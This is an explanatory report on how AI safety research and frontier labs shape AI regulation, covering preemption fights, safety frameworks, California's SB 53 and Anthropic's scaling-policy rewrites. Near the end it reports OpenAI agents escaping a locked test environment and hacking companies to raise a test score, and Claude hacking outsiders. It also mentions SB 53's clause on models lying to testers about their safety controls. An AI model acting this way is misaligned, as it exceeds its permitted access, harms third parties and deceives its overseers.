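# How AI safety research figures in frontier labs' policy work, and how much influence it has on regulation

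## Who takes part in making rules for frontier AI, and what would count as influence?

Frontier AI regulation is the set of laws and official rules for companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments have begun to decide what these companies must do about severe harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or a system escaping human control. Much of what lawmakers know about such harms comes from AI safety research, the technical and policy work on preventing them. Many of these researchers work for the companies that the rules would bind, and those companies also lobby governments and propose laws for their own industry. People therefore disagree about how much the research shapes the rules, how much commercial interest does, and how much politicians would have done without either.

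### The parties

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with models advanced enough to fall under a planned Senate bill.

Safety researchers at a lab test models for dangerous abilities and look for ways to keep the models under control. They also contribute to the lab's safety framework, a published document that describes which dangerous abilities the lab tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The lab's policy staff meet legislators, answer government consultations and set out the company's position on bills. A proposal they take to a legislature may have begun with a researcher's finding, a business interest, or both.

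Safety advocates, such as Encode and the Center for AI Safety, are organisations and people outside the labs who campaign for laws against severe AI risks. The labs also have other critics, such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group that also defends state AI laws but has concerns well beyond catastrophes. Independent evaluators are outside bodies that test models or check a lab's safety practices. They have a stake in regulation because a law that requires outside testing creates work for them.

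Trade associations represent many companies. A lab can support a rule in its own name while an association it helps fund opposes it, so the lab's public statements may not fully reflect what it is lobbying for.

Legislators, governors, presidents, agencies and courts make the decisions. According to Stan's account of the Reuters report, three senators were running the talks on a federal bill in September 2026: Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Cruz's committee oversees the Commerce Department, which has its own AI safety researchers. In the EU, the European Commission proposes laws, which the European Parliament and the member states amend and adopt. In the UK, the government usually introduces the bills that Parliament passes.

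### How research reaches a law

One way safety research can influence regulation is through the labs. A researcher proposes a test for some dangerous ability, the lab writes the test into its safety framework, and the lab's policy staff later recommend that the law require every frontier lab to have such a framework. Lawmakers then receive the idea from a company that has reasons to prefer some versions of it to others.

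Researchers can also reach lawmakers directly by testifying at hearings or sitting on government-appointed expert panels. Advocacy groups can go further and sponsor a bill, which in California means bringing a proposal to a legislator and campaigning for it. Safety advocates did this with SB 1047, the frontier AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

The public can also take part by commenting when agencies ask for input. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a US agency generally publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments from anyone, and must consider them before it issues the final version. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Businesses submitted 709 of them, more than any other group. At equal length, comments from universities and from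 civil society organisations each cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the business rate, which Tran and colleagues interpret as a division of labour between firms and the associations that represent them.

So a lot of research reaches the agencies, but it is much less clear whether it changes their decisions. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this because a record of having considered a comment helps an agency defend its rule in court.

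### Preemption

Almost every American dispute over AI rules is also about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. The doctrine rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) distinguishes two main forms. Preemption is express when the text of a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law. It is implied when courts infer it from the structure and purpose of the federal law, because federal rules leave no room for state ones, a company cannot obey both, or the state law obstructs what Congress wanted.

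Congress can limit the effect with a savings clause, a provision that shields certain kinds of state law, but a statute's wording does not always determine which state laws survive. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a car-safety case, the Supreme Court held that a federal scheme overrode state-law claims that the statute's preemption clause did not expressly cover.

States' freedom to set their own rules depends largely on whether the federal rule is a floor or a ceiling. ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law nonprofit, gives the Clean Water Act as an example of a floor, because states may set stricter pollution standards than the federal one but not weaker ones. Under a ceiling, states may not go beyond the federal standard.

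Supporters of broad preemption cite the benefits of uniform rules and the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents answer that states can experiment and are closer to their voters, and that state courts compensate people whom federal rules fail to protect. The argument is especially contentious in AI because the states acted before the federal government. California had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

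Congress considered preempting state AI laws twice in 2025, in the "Big Beautiful Bill" and in the annual defence bill, but both attempts failed (Ropes & Gray, *Trump Attempts to Preempt State AI Regulation Through Executive Order*, 2025). On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, director of the privacy group EPIC, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). By June 2026 states were increasingly regulating AI anyway (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026).

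Federal pressure can affect state bills even without a preemptive statute. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill for developers that train a model with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, with penalties capped at $1 million. The Next Web (2026) called the bill modest. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it died in the state senate after a letter from the administration. This sequence suggests that the letter had an effect, though the senators may have had other reasons to drop the bill.

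In Congress, preemption of state AI laws has become part of a bargain over federal rules. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. In return, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The two representatives' bill, H.R. 9925, would bar new state obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. In November Trahan called instead for a federal minimum standard that would let states keep more protective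 laws.

Preemption makes it harder to judge who wants stronger rules. A federal audit requirement adds protection if it is a floor that states can exceed, but if it is a ceiling, it reduces protection in any state that already requires stricter audits. A company that campaigns for federal audits may therefore be asking for more regulation than it now faces or for less, depending on the preemption clause.

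### Access and influence

An actor has access if it can make its case to decision-makers, and influence if it causes them to decide differently than they otherwise would have. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) likewise treats influence as a causal relation between what an actor wants and what happens. One source for the Reuters report on the Senate bill was a lobbyist involved in the talks. That involvement shows that the lobbyist had access, but not whether the bill changed as a result.

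Claims about the influence of safety research can refer to any of four things:

- Access: a researcher, advocate or company gets a meeting, a seat on a panel or a place on a witness list.
- Adoption of ideas: a lab, legislator or agency takes up an idea from safety research and argues for it.
- Change in the text of a rule: a bill, law or regulation has different wording because of what someone did.
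- Change in company behaviour: a lab runs a test, publishes a document or delays a release when it would otherwise not have done so.

Research can influence what legislators propose, what the law requires, and what labs do. These effects often come in that order, but any of them can happen without the next. A legislator may put an idea in a bill that then fails. A law may require only what the labs already do, so that it doesn't change their conduct at first, though it may stop a lab from abandoning the practice later. A lab may also change its conduct without any law, because its own researchers persuaded its management.

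Influence can leave few traces. Some of it comes through agenda-setting, before there is a bill to lobby on. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, and agenda-setting came up as a channel of industry influence in 15 of the interviews. Legislators may also soften a proposal because they expect a company to invest elsewhere otherwise, even if the company has said nothing. Dür adds that a group can lose ground and still have been influential if it prevented an outcome it considered worse.

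### An invented example

Suppose a state is considering a bill on frontier models. A lab and an advocacy group both ask for audits of safety practices. The law that passes requires audits, and both declare success.

"Audits" can mean many things, so we can place the possible laws on a scale from 0, no audits, to 10, frequent audits by state-appointed inspectors with published results. The lab wants a 4, with an auditor of its own choosing and a confidential report. The group wants a 9. The final law is a 5, much closer to the lab's position, so someone who simply compared requests with results would credit the lab.

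Now consider two histories that fit these facts equally well. In one, the bill's author would have settled for a 2, and the group's campaign raised it to 5, while the lab's support made no difference. In the other, the author wanted an 8 from the start, and the lab bargained it down to 5, while the group's campaign made no difference. Let P be the position an actor wants, F the final law, and C the law that would have passed without that actor's efforts. A rough measure is then:

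influence = |P − C| − |P − F|

In the first history, the group scores |9 − 2| − |9 − 5| = 3 and the lab scores 0. In the second, the lab scores |4 − 8| − |4 − 5| = 3 and the group scores 0. Both histories have the same public requests and the same law, but in the second the lab publicly called for audits and made them weaker.

Nobody observes C, so Schneider and Baltz, in work that Dür describes, used a stand-in when they studied 15 European Commission proposals. They measured how far each country's position had moved towards an interest group's ideal since the lead ministry first stated its view. This is workable, but it misses any influence on the ministry before it took that view. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that judgments of success differ depending on whether researchers consider the reversion point, which is roughly what would apply if no new decision were made.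 The various ways of including it gave largely similar findings.

Three kinds of evidence help estimate C. Successive drafts show when the audit clause appeared and how it changed. If the first draft had state inspectors and a later one let the lab choose its auditor, the second history becomes more likely. Dated position statements show who asked for what and when. A lab that endorsed audits only once the bill was sure to pass probably did not cause the requirement, though it may have shaped the details. Participants can explain why a clause changed, which the documents often leave out.

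Testimony needs the most care because lobbyists may exaggerate their influence to impress their members or play it down to avoid provoking opponents, and officials like to insist on their independence. Dür notes that in European trade policy, campaign groups and business lobbyists each complained of the other's power. Tracing a decision step by step tends to understate influence because private conversations leave gaps in the record, while comparing what groups wanted with the outcome tends to overstate it. Dür recommends combining methods, and a claim about influence is stronger when drafts, dates and testimony all support it.

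### Why agreement does not establish capture

The same problem affects the charge that labs have captured their regulators. Regulatory capture occurs when industry influence shifts regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2013) argued that much of the research on capture had shown only that decisions correlate with what the regulated industry wants. This correlation may reflect capture, but it may also reflect ordinary representation, or a case where the public and the industry happen to want the same thing.

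In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) say that a claim of capture should give an account of the public interest that others can contest. It should also show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry, and that deliberate action by the industry plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. As a cautionary example, they cite an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the new federal railroad commission, because the commission could be made useful to the railroads. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it shows only that one interested observer expected capture.

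Carpenter and Moss concede that their standard may miss real cases, because intent is hard to prove. The standard is also hard to apply to a law that is still being written. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that the statutes Congress has passed could measure the public interest, so that capture would be a departure from a statute's purpose. That may work for an agency with a settled mandate, but in frontier AI the main fight is over what the statutes should be, and both sides claim to speak for the public interest.

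## Which ideas from safety research have reached the labs' proposals and the law?

The safety framework has influenced law more than any other idea from safety research. In this document, a developer promises to take certain precautions if a model crosses a set threshold. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice all now call for one from developers of the most capable models. In 2023 researchers also discussed government licences and a duty to stop development when precautions fall short, but those ideas have made much less progress.

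### Where the safety framework came from

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) made an early and detailed case for special rules for the most capable models. Three of its six lead authors worked at labs, two at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind, though they did not write on their employers' behalf. The paper argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly during development, and that misuse is hard to prevent once a model is widely used. It therefore recommended that developers test each model for dangerous abilities, let outside experts examine it, and use the results to decide whether and how to release it. It also described a path to law in which developers would pilot safety practices with academics and civil society, and these would mature into standards that governments could later make compulsory.

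Meanwhile ARC Evals, an evaluation group that has since taken the name METR, was studying whether AI agents built on language models could acquire resources and copy themselves. A test result alone does not tell a company what to do, so the group worked out a policy to go with the tests. In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), it recommended that a developer settle five things:

- which test results would make it unsafe to build more capable models
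- which protections it needs in order to contain the risks
- how it will catch warning signs in time
- whether it will pause if its protections fall behind
- how outsiders can check that it keeps its word

Under METR's scheme, if tests show that a model could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon, the developer would have to stop users from getting that help and protect the model against theft. If it could not stop users from getting that help, it would not deploy the model, even internally. If it could not protect the model against theft, it would stop developing further models with that ability until its security improved.

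A California bill that would require labs to practise "responsible scaling" was public before Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect, which bears on who influenced whom. TIME reported on the bill, state senator Scott Wiener's SB 294, on September 13, 2023. Anthropic's policy took effect on September 19, and METR's post followed on September 26. METR credits much of the idea to Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center. Wiener's team consulted the centre on the bill, according to his office's press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, recalls helping METR develop and pitch the idea in 2023.

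A small circle of researchers got the same idea to a lab and a legislator at almost the same time. Wiener's proposal, SB 294, came out before Anthropic published its policy, which is evidence against the idea that California copied a lab's document. Anthropic added a working example. SB 294 was only an "intent bill", a statement of aims that Wiener released for comment before drafting full legislation.

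### From one lab's policy to an international pledge

Anthropic's first policy grouped precautions into AI Safety Levels. If a model reached certain abilities, such as giving real help with biological weapons, it would move to the next level, which required stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic defined the second and third levels in detail and left the later ones largely undefined. Anthropic (2026) notes in its own assessment of the policy that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

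The policy also changed what Anthropic did before any law required it. Karnofsky believes that without the policy, the company would not have made its models so hard to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their restrictions, on chemical and biological weapons. Researchers prioritized classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers, largely because of pressure from the policy. Karnofsky advised on this work and so has a stake in it, but he also doubts whether it deserved all the effort it got and worries that the policy drew attention away from more routine security.

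In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments turned the idea into an international pledge at a summit in Seoul. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that sixteen companies signed at first, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) later added more names. The signatories included Google, OpenAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. According to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company agreed to publish a framework with the thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

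The pledge was voluntary, and some companies did not keep it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that twelve companies had published frameworks and that six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu, had not.

### What the law kept

According to Anthropic's summary when it endorsed the bill, California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, release a report on catastrophic risks before they deploy a powerful new model, and pay penalties if they break their framework's commitments. Anthropic says the principles behind voluntary frameworks, including its own, helped inform SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European code. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, also describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for all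 three.

Incident reporting also went from a research proposal to law. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested that companies might have to report accidents above a certain severity. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. One kind of reportable incident comes directly from safety researchers' worry that a model might deceive the people testing it. A developer must report catching a model lying about how well its safety controls work if the lie materially raises the risk of catastrophe. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2025), Wiener's office calls this requirement a world first. It is hard to see who else would have thought to ask for this clause, so it is good evidence that safety research changed the text of a law.

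The evidence of influence is weaker for whistleblower protection. The 2023 paper recommended it, and SB 53 protects lab employees who reveal critical risks or violations of the act. But the paper also mentioned similar schemes in other industries, and a legislator could have taken the idea from those.

The labs have so far adopted independent evaluation more than Californian law has. Wiener's SB 294 envisaged a body to check companies' disclosures and carry out audits. His next attempt, SB 1047, would have set up a state entity to oversee developers, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Neither Wiener's office nor Anthropic lists an outside audit among the duties in SB 53.

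Outside evaluators test models largely on the labs' terms. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments use only public information and publicly available products. When a developer grants deeper access, it usually does so under a private contract and can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what the evaluator publishes. Miles Brundage, the lead author, was at OpenAI when he contributed to the 2023 paper. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance. It places the best current practice at the first level and describes the top two as not yet feasible.

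Anthropic now gives a METR team what it calls employee-like access. This is a real change in the company's behaviour, but no law requires it, so Anthropic could end the arrangement.

### What fell away

California's SB 53, adopted in 2025, does not require licences for frontier models. Anderljung and colleagues, including researchers employed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had discussed this stronger rule in 2023. Developers would need a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly to develop one. Governments already require licences in aviation, drug manufacturing and banking. The researchers thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where other approaches looked inadequate.

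SB 53 also creates no new liability for harms, according to Wiener's office. SB 294 had proposed "strong liability" for developers who failed to take appropriate precautions against foreseeable risks. That is closer to ordinary negligence than to strict liability, under which a developer would have to pay for harm that its model caused even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. SB 294 would also have made cloud companies check the identity of customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model, but that duty does not appear in the office's summary of SB 53. CalCompute, a proposal for a public computing cluster, remained in the legislation from the first bill to the last.

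No binding duty to halt development has become law either. METR had recommended that developers be ready to pause, and the Seoul signatories promised not to build or release models above their own thresholds. But Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that no regulation had come close to requiring a pause, or even specific ambitious precautions.

Lobbying could explain some of these losses. Karnofsky suggests another reason: policymakers care enormously about what is feasible without slowing the industry down, so they find it much easier to require what labs already do. If he is right, labs can keep a measure out of the law without campaigning against it, because legislators will consider it impractical if no lab has adopted it.

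### Holding a company to its own text

This preference for existing practice means that the law partly requires labs to do what they already did. Anthropic said in its endorsement that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many other labs already followed, and Wiener's office said that the bill codified voluntary commitments. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of a framework that the company itself writes. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

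Anthropic has often revised its scaling policy, sometimes just as a commitment began to apply. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. Its new version of the policy extended the interval to six months, to avoid rushed testing. In May 2025, the same month it first applied its third level of safeguards, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, on the grounds that the relevant threats did not depend on them. Anthropic itself judged whether its reasons for both changes were good enough.

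Anthropic also published the Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to address its legal obligations. Stelling and colleagues considered the company's voluntary scaling policy more comprehensive than the framework. A lab can therefore promise more in a voluntary policy than in the document it writes for regulators.

How much a framework law achieves depends on how much the frameworks promise. Stelling and colleagues, working at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area. Each framework received between 0% and 100% on each criterion, and vague wording such as "may consider" scored lower than a firm commitment. They then took weighted averages, giving equal weight to four broad areas.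 The "peer ceiling" is the score a company would get if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Median of 12 | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 21% | 28% | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 38% | 27% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 12% | 20% | 75% |
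| Overall | 34% | 33% | 20% | 18% | 54% |

No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Almost none had a process for finding previously unidentified kinds of risk. Most frameworks left important decisions, such as whether to pause development, to the company's discretion, and it was often unclear who would have the final say. Some commitments had also weakened. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published in August 2025, left them out. The month before, xAI had released Grok 4, whose cybersecurity test results exceeded the draft thresholds.

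These scores need some care because the researchers chose a deliberately demanding benchmark and scored only what each company had written down, so a careful company that documented little would do badly. They also could not tell whether a company kept its promises or had set sensible thresholds. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The peer ceiling is harder to criticize as unrealistic, because it consists entirely of commitments that some company has already made. At 54%, it is three times the median, so a legislator could ask for far more than most labs promise without going beyond existing commitments.

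### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

The study scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, in which the company committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary, whatever competitors did.

The promise always had an exception. METR's original proposal allowed a developer to continue if others were racing ahead dangerously, provided it said openly that its work was no longer safe. Williams and Freund trace how the exception in Anthropic's policy grew. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being close to causing a global catastrophe. From the policy's second version on, it could apply whenever a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

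On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment. It gave three reasons:

- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Even a long laboratory trial had not settled the matter.
- Governments had moved slowly and had come to put competitiveness and growth first.
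- No company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgment of risk. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down, which would have hurt it badly, so it was under enormous pressure to find that the model had not crossed it. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure. He also says a voluntary pause was never a core goal of scaling policies.

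Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely concluded that it had broken its commitments, and that some now see lab commitments in general as worthless. Williams and Freund at first feared that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other labs would weaken their own frameworks without offering anything in return. They later took a more favourable view, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and partly because it kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish more. They also pointed out that if one company cannot solve the problem alone, Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation.

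Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For AI that can automate research, it recommends that every developer make a strong case that even users backed by powerful states could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises exploratory security projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. It must also publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a "roadmap" of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments.

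Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk, in which case it must match them. Otherwise, pausing is optional. A risk report must have outside review only if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for it.

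The definition of "highly capable" has also changed. A model can meet it if AI doubles the pace of AI progress. If training would normally become nine times more effective in a year, doubling the pace would make it 81 times more effective. In July Anthropic specified that the threshold does not apply if AI is dramatically speeding up research but the overall pace of progress stays level because other sources of progress are slowing. The company explained that it wants to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which has proved hard to define.

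### Does codifying existing practice prevent backsliding?

Anthropic answers the charge of circularity by arguing that voluntary practices are fragile. As models become more powerful, labs have more reason to cut back on safety work and disclosure to compete. A law prevents them from competing in that way, and it also binds labs that were less careful to begin with. For instance, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document describing a model's tests and limits, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a report before such a release.

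The February rewrite tested this argument, because California had already passed SB 53. The law had never required a commitment to pause, so it did not keep Anthropic's in place. It does still require the company to publish a framework and report on its models' risks. A law can therefore protect the practices it requires, which in this case are mostly about disclosure. A company can still drop its other promises, unless they are also in the framework that the law enforces.

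A second argument for codification is that it gives legislators a base to build on. METR expected outsiders to seek higher standards than developers had set for themselves, and saw company policies as practice for stricter rules. Karnofsky hopes that regulation can require more as labs adopt more precautions that do not slow them down. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it called for later rules to require more detail about tests and safeguards, and for regulators to have the power to update requirements.

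This depends on labs continuing to adopt precautions that the law does not yet require, and a framework law can discourage them from putting those precautions in writing. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability. A lab's lawyers have good reason to prefer vague promises if a state can fine the lab only for breaking precise ones. Legislators could avoid this by requiring every framework to include a minimum set of commitments, starting with some that labs have already made.

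## Do safety researchers inside the labs shape what the labs ask for?

Safety researchers seem to have more influence over what a lab promises about its own models than over what it asks of legislators. At Anthropic, for instance, Holden Karnofsky led the February 2026 rewrite of the scaling policy. No comparable public account shows a researcher deciding a lab's position on a bill. When lab employees disagreed with their companies over California's SB 1047 in 2024, they wrote to the governor in their own names. By 2026 researchers and chief executives were both asking for a way to slow AI development, but the same events had alarmed both groups, so their agreement doesn't prove that the researchers persuaded the executives.

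### Who decides a lab's position

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sets out the company's main proposals under his own name in essays such as *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder, led its policy advocacy in 2025 and was Head of Public Benefit by July 2026. Hashim reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that Anthony Cimino, the head of federal affairs, answered critics when a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked in October.

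OpenAI separates research from government affairs more visibly. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, signed the company's 2025 letter to California Governor Gavin Newsom. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, hold separate posts. The division is harder to see at Google DeepMind because it belongs to a much larger company with its own lobbyists. Anca Dragan runs AI safety and alignment at Google, and Jasjeet Sekhon is DeepMind's chief strategy officer, but their titles don't show who decides Google's position on a bill.

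These titles also don't show who reports to whom. None of the three labs appears to have published how it decides what to ask for, who must approve the requests, or whether safety researchers see them first. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a lab overruled its researchers or never consulted them.

This matters most when a lab tells lawmakers something about safety itself. In 2026 Anthropic wrote to Congress about incidents in which its model Claude had hacked outsiders. It blamed a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later backed away from that explanation. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included the letter in a list of complaints about the company, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic employs researchers to determine whether a model has misaligned goals, but it isn't publicly known whether any of them approved the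 letter's wording. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better and took responsibility. This is consistent with his having the final say, though most chief executives would do the same.

Researchers have some bargaining power. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), which relays an Axios report, competition for staff in 2025 pushed some researchers' pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Many can also speak publicly about their work and the wider AI race. A lab that ignores them may lose them to a competitor and damage its reputation. Axios thought this power extended to political strategy, citing OpenAI president Greg Brockman's decision to abandon plans for an additional $25 million, though he may have had other reasons.

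### Lab employees against their own companies on SB 1047

In September 2024, more than a hundred current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI wrote to Newsom in a personal capacity, asking him to sign SB 1047. They argued that the most powerful models might soon make it easier to get biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and that companies could reasonably test for such dangers and guard against them.

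OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, then told Newsom that the benefits of the final version probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, xAI's chief executive, supported it. So signers from three of the five companies contradicted their current or former employers.

The letter made it harder to present the companies' opposition as the view of everyone who understood the technology. But the signers were self-selected, and some had already left the companies, so it is weak evidence of what most researchers there thought. It also had no visible effect on the decision. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it later that month.

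### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

The following August, with SB 53 before the California legislature, Lehane wrote to Newsom on OpenAI's behalf. Without naming the bill, he asked the state to treat a developer as compliant with its rules if the developer had signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code, and had agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, evaluate its models. Under Lehane's proposal, OpenAI could have satisfied California's rules by doing what it had already said it would do.

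Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, published a rebuttal that went through the letter passage by passage. He made several objections:

- SB 53 would make companies publish certain safety documents in all cases, while the European code required publication only where "necessary".
- OpenAI could withdraw from its agreement with CAISI whenever it liked. CAISI had about a dozen technical staff and no power to regulate.
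- A company can sign the European code and then break it, and California would have no way to check or to enforce it.

Brundage also objected to how Lehane described OpenAI's mission. Lehane wrote of "building" AI that benefits everyone, whereas the company's official mission is to "ensure" that artificial general intelligence does so. A company can claim to be building beneficial AI simply by releasing products, but ensuring a good outcome may also require it to support laws that constrain it. Brundage accused the global affairs team of habitually rewording the mission to suit the business.

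This is good evidence that OpenAI's lobbyists and at least one of its former policy researchers had very different ideas of what the company should want from the law. It's weaker evidence about how OpenAI made the decision, because Brundage had left by then and it isn't publicly known whether any safety researcher still at the company saw the letter before Lehane sent it.

### Did the 2026 letter lead to the calls for a slowdown?

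The employees who backed SB 1047 mostly disagreed with their companies' leaders about the bill. But in July 2026, many of those leaders joined employees in signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which lists 1,171 signers from frontier AI companies, including Amodei, Clark, Pachocki, Chen, Dragan and Sekhon. The day after it came out, Nolan (2026) reported a slightly higher count in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

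In their letter, the signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems. No company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the technical means or institutions to coordinate a slowdown. The signers therefore asked for the option to slow down later, and did not call for an immediate slowdown.

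Within seven weeks, several chief executives had gone further:

- On July 21, a week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, felt this breach "viscerally" and paused the company's model training.
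- On July 28, the employees published their letter. By July 30, Altman had said on a podcast that "we may have to pace" AI development.
- On September 7, after a weekend of worried blog posts from OpenAI, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post that drew 159 million views, according to Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*.
- On the weekend of September 12, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. Altman and Musk responded favourably, as Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026).

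The employees' letter can hardly have converted Amodei to its request, since he had signed it himself. In September he gave two reasons for now wanting a slowdown: AI had been speeding up AI research since about the summer, and the Hugging Face incident had persuaded him that a more capable swarm of agents could cause catastrophic damage. The employees had also been worried about automated research, and Altman's July comments also point to the incident. Much of the agreement between employees and lab leaders therefore came from reacting to the same developments.

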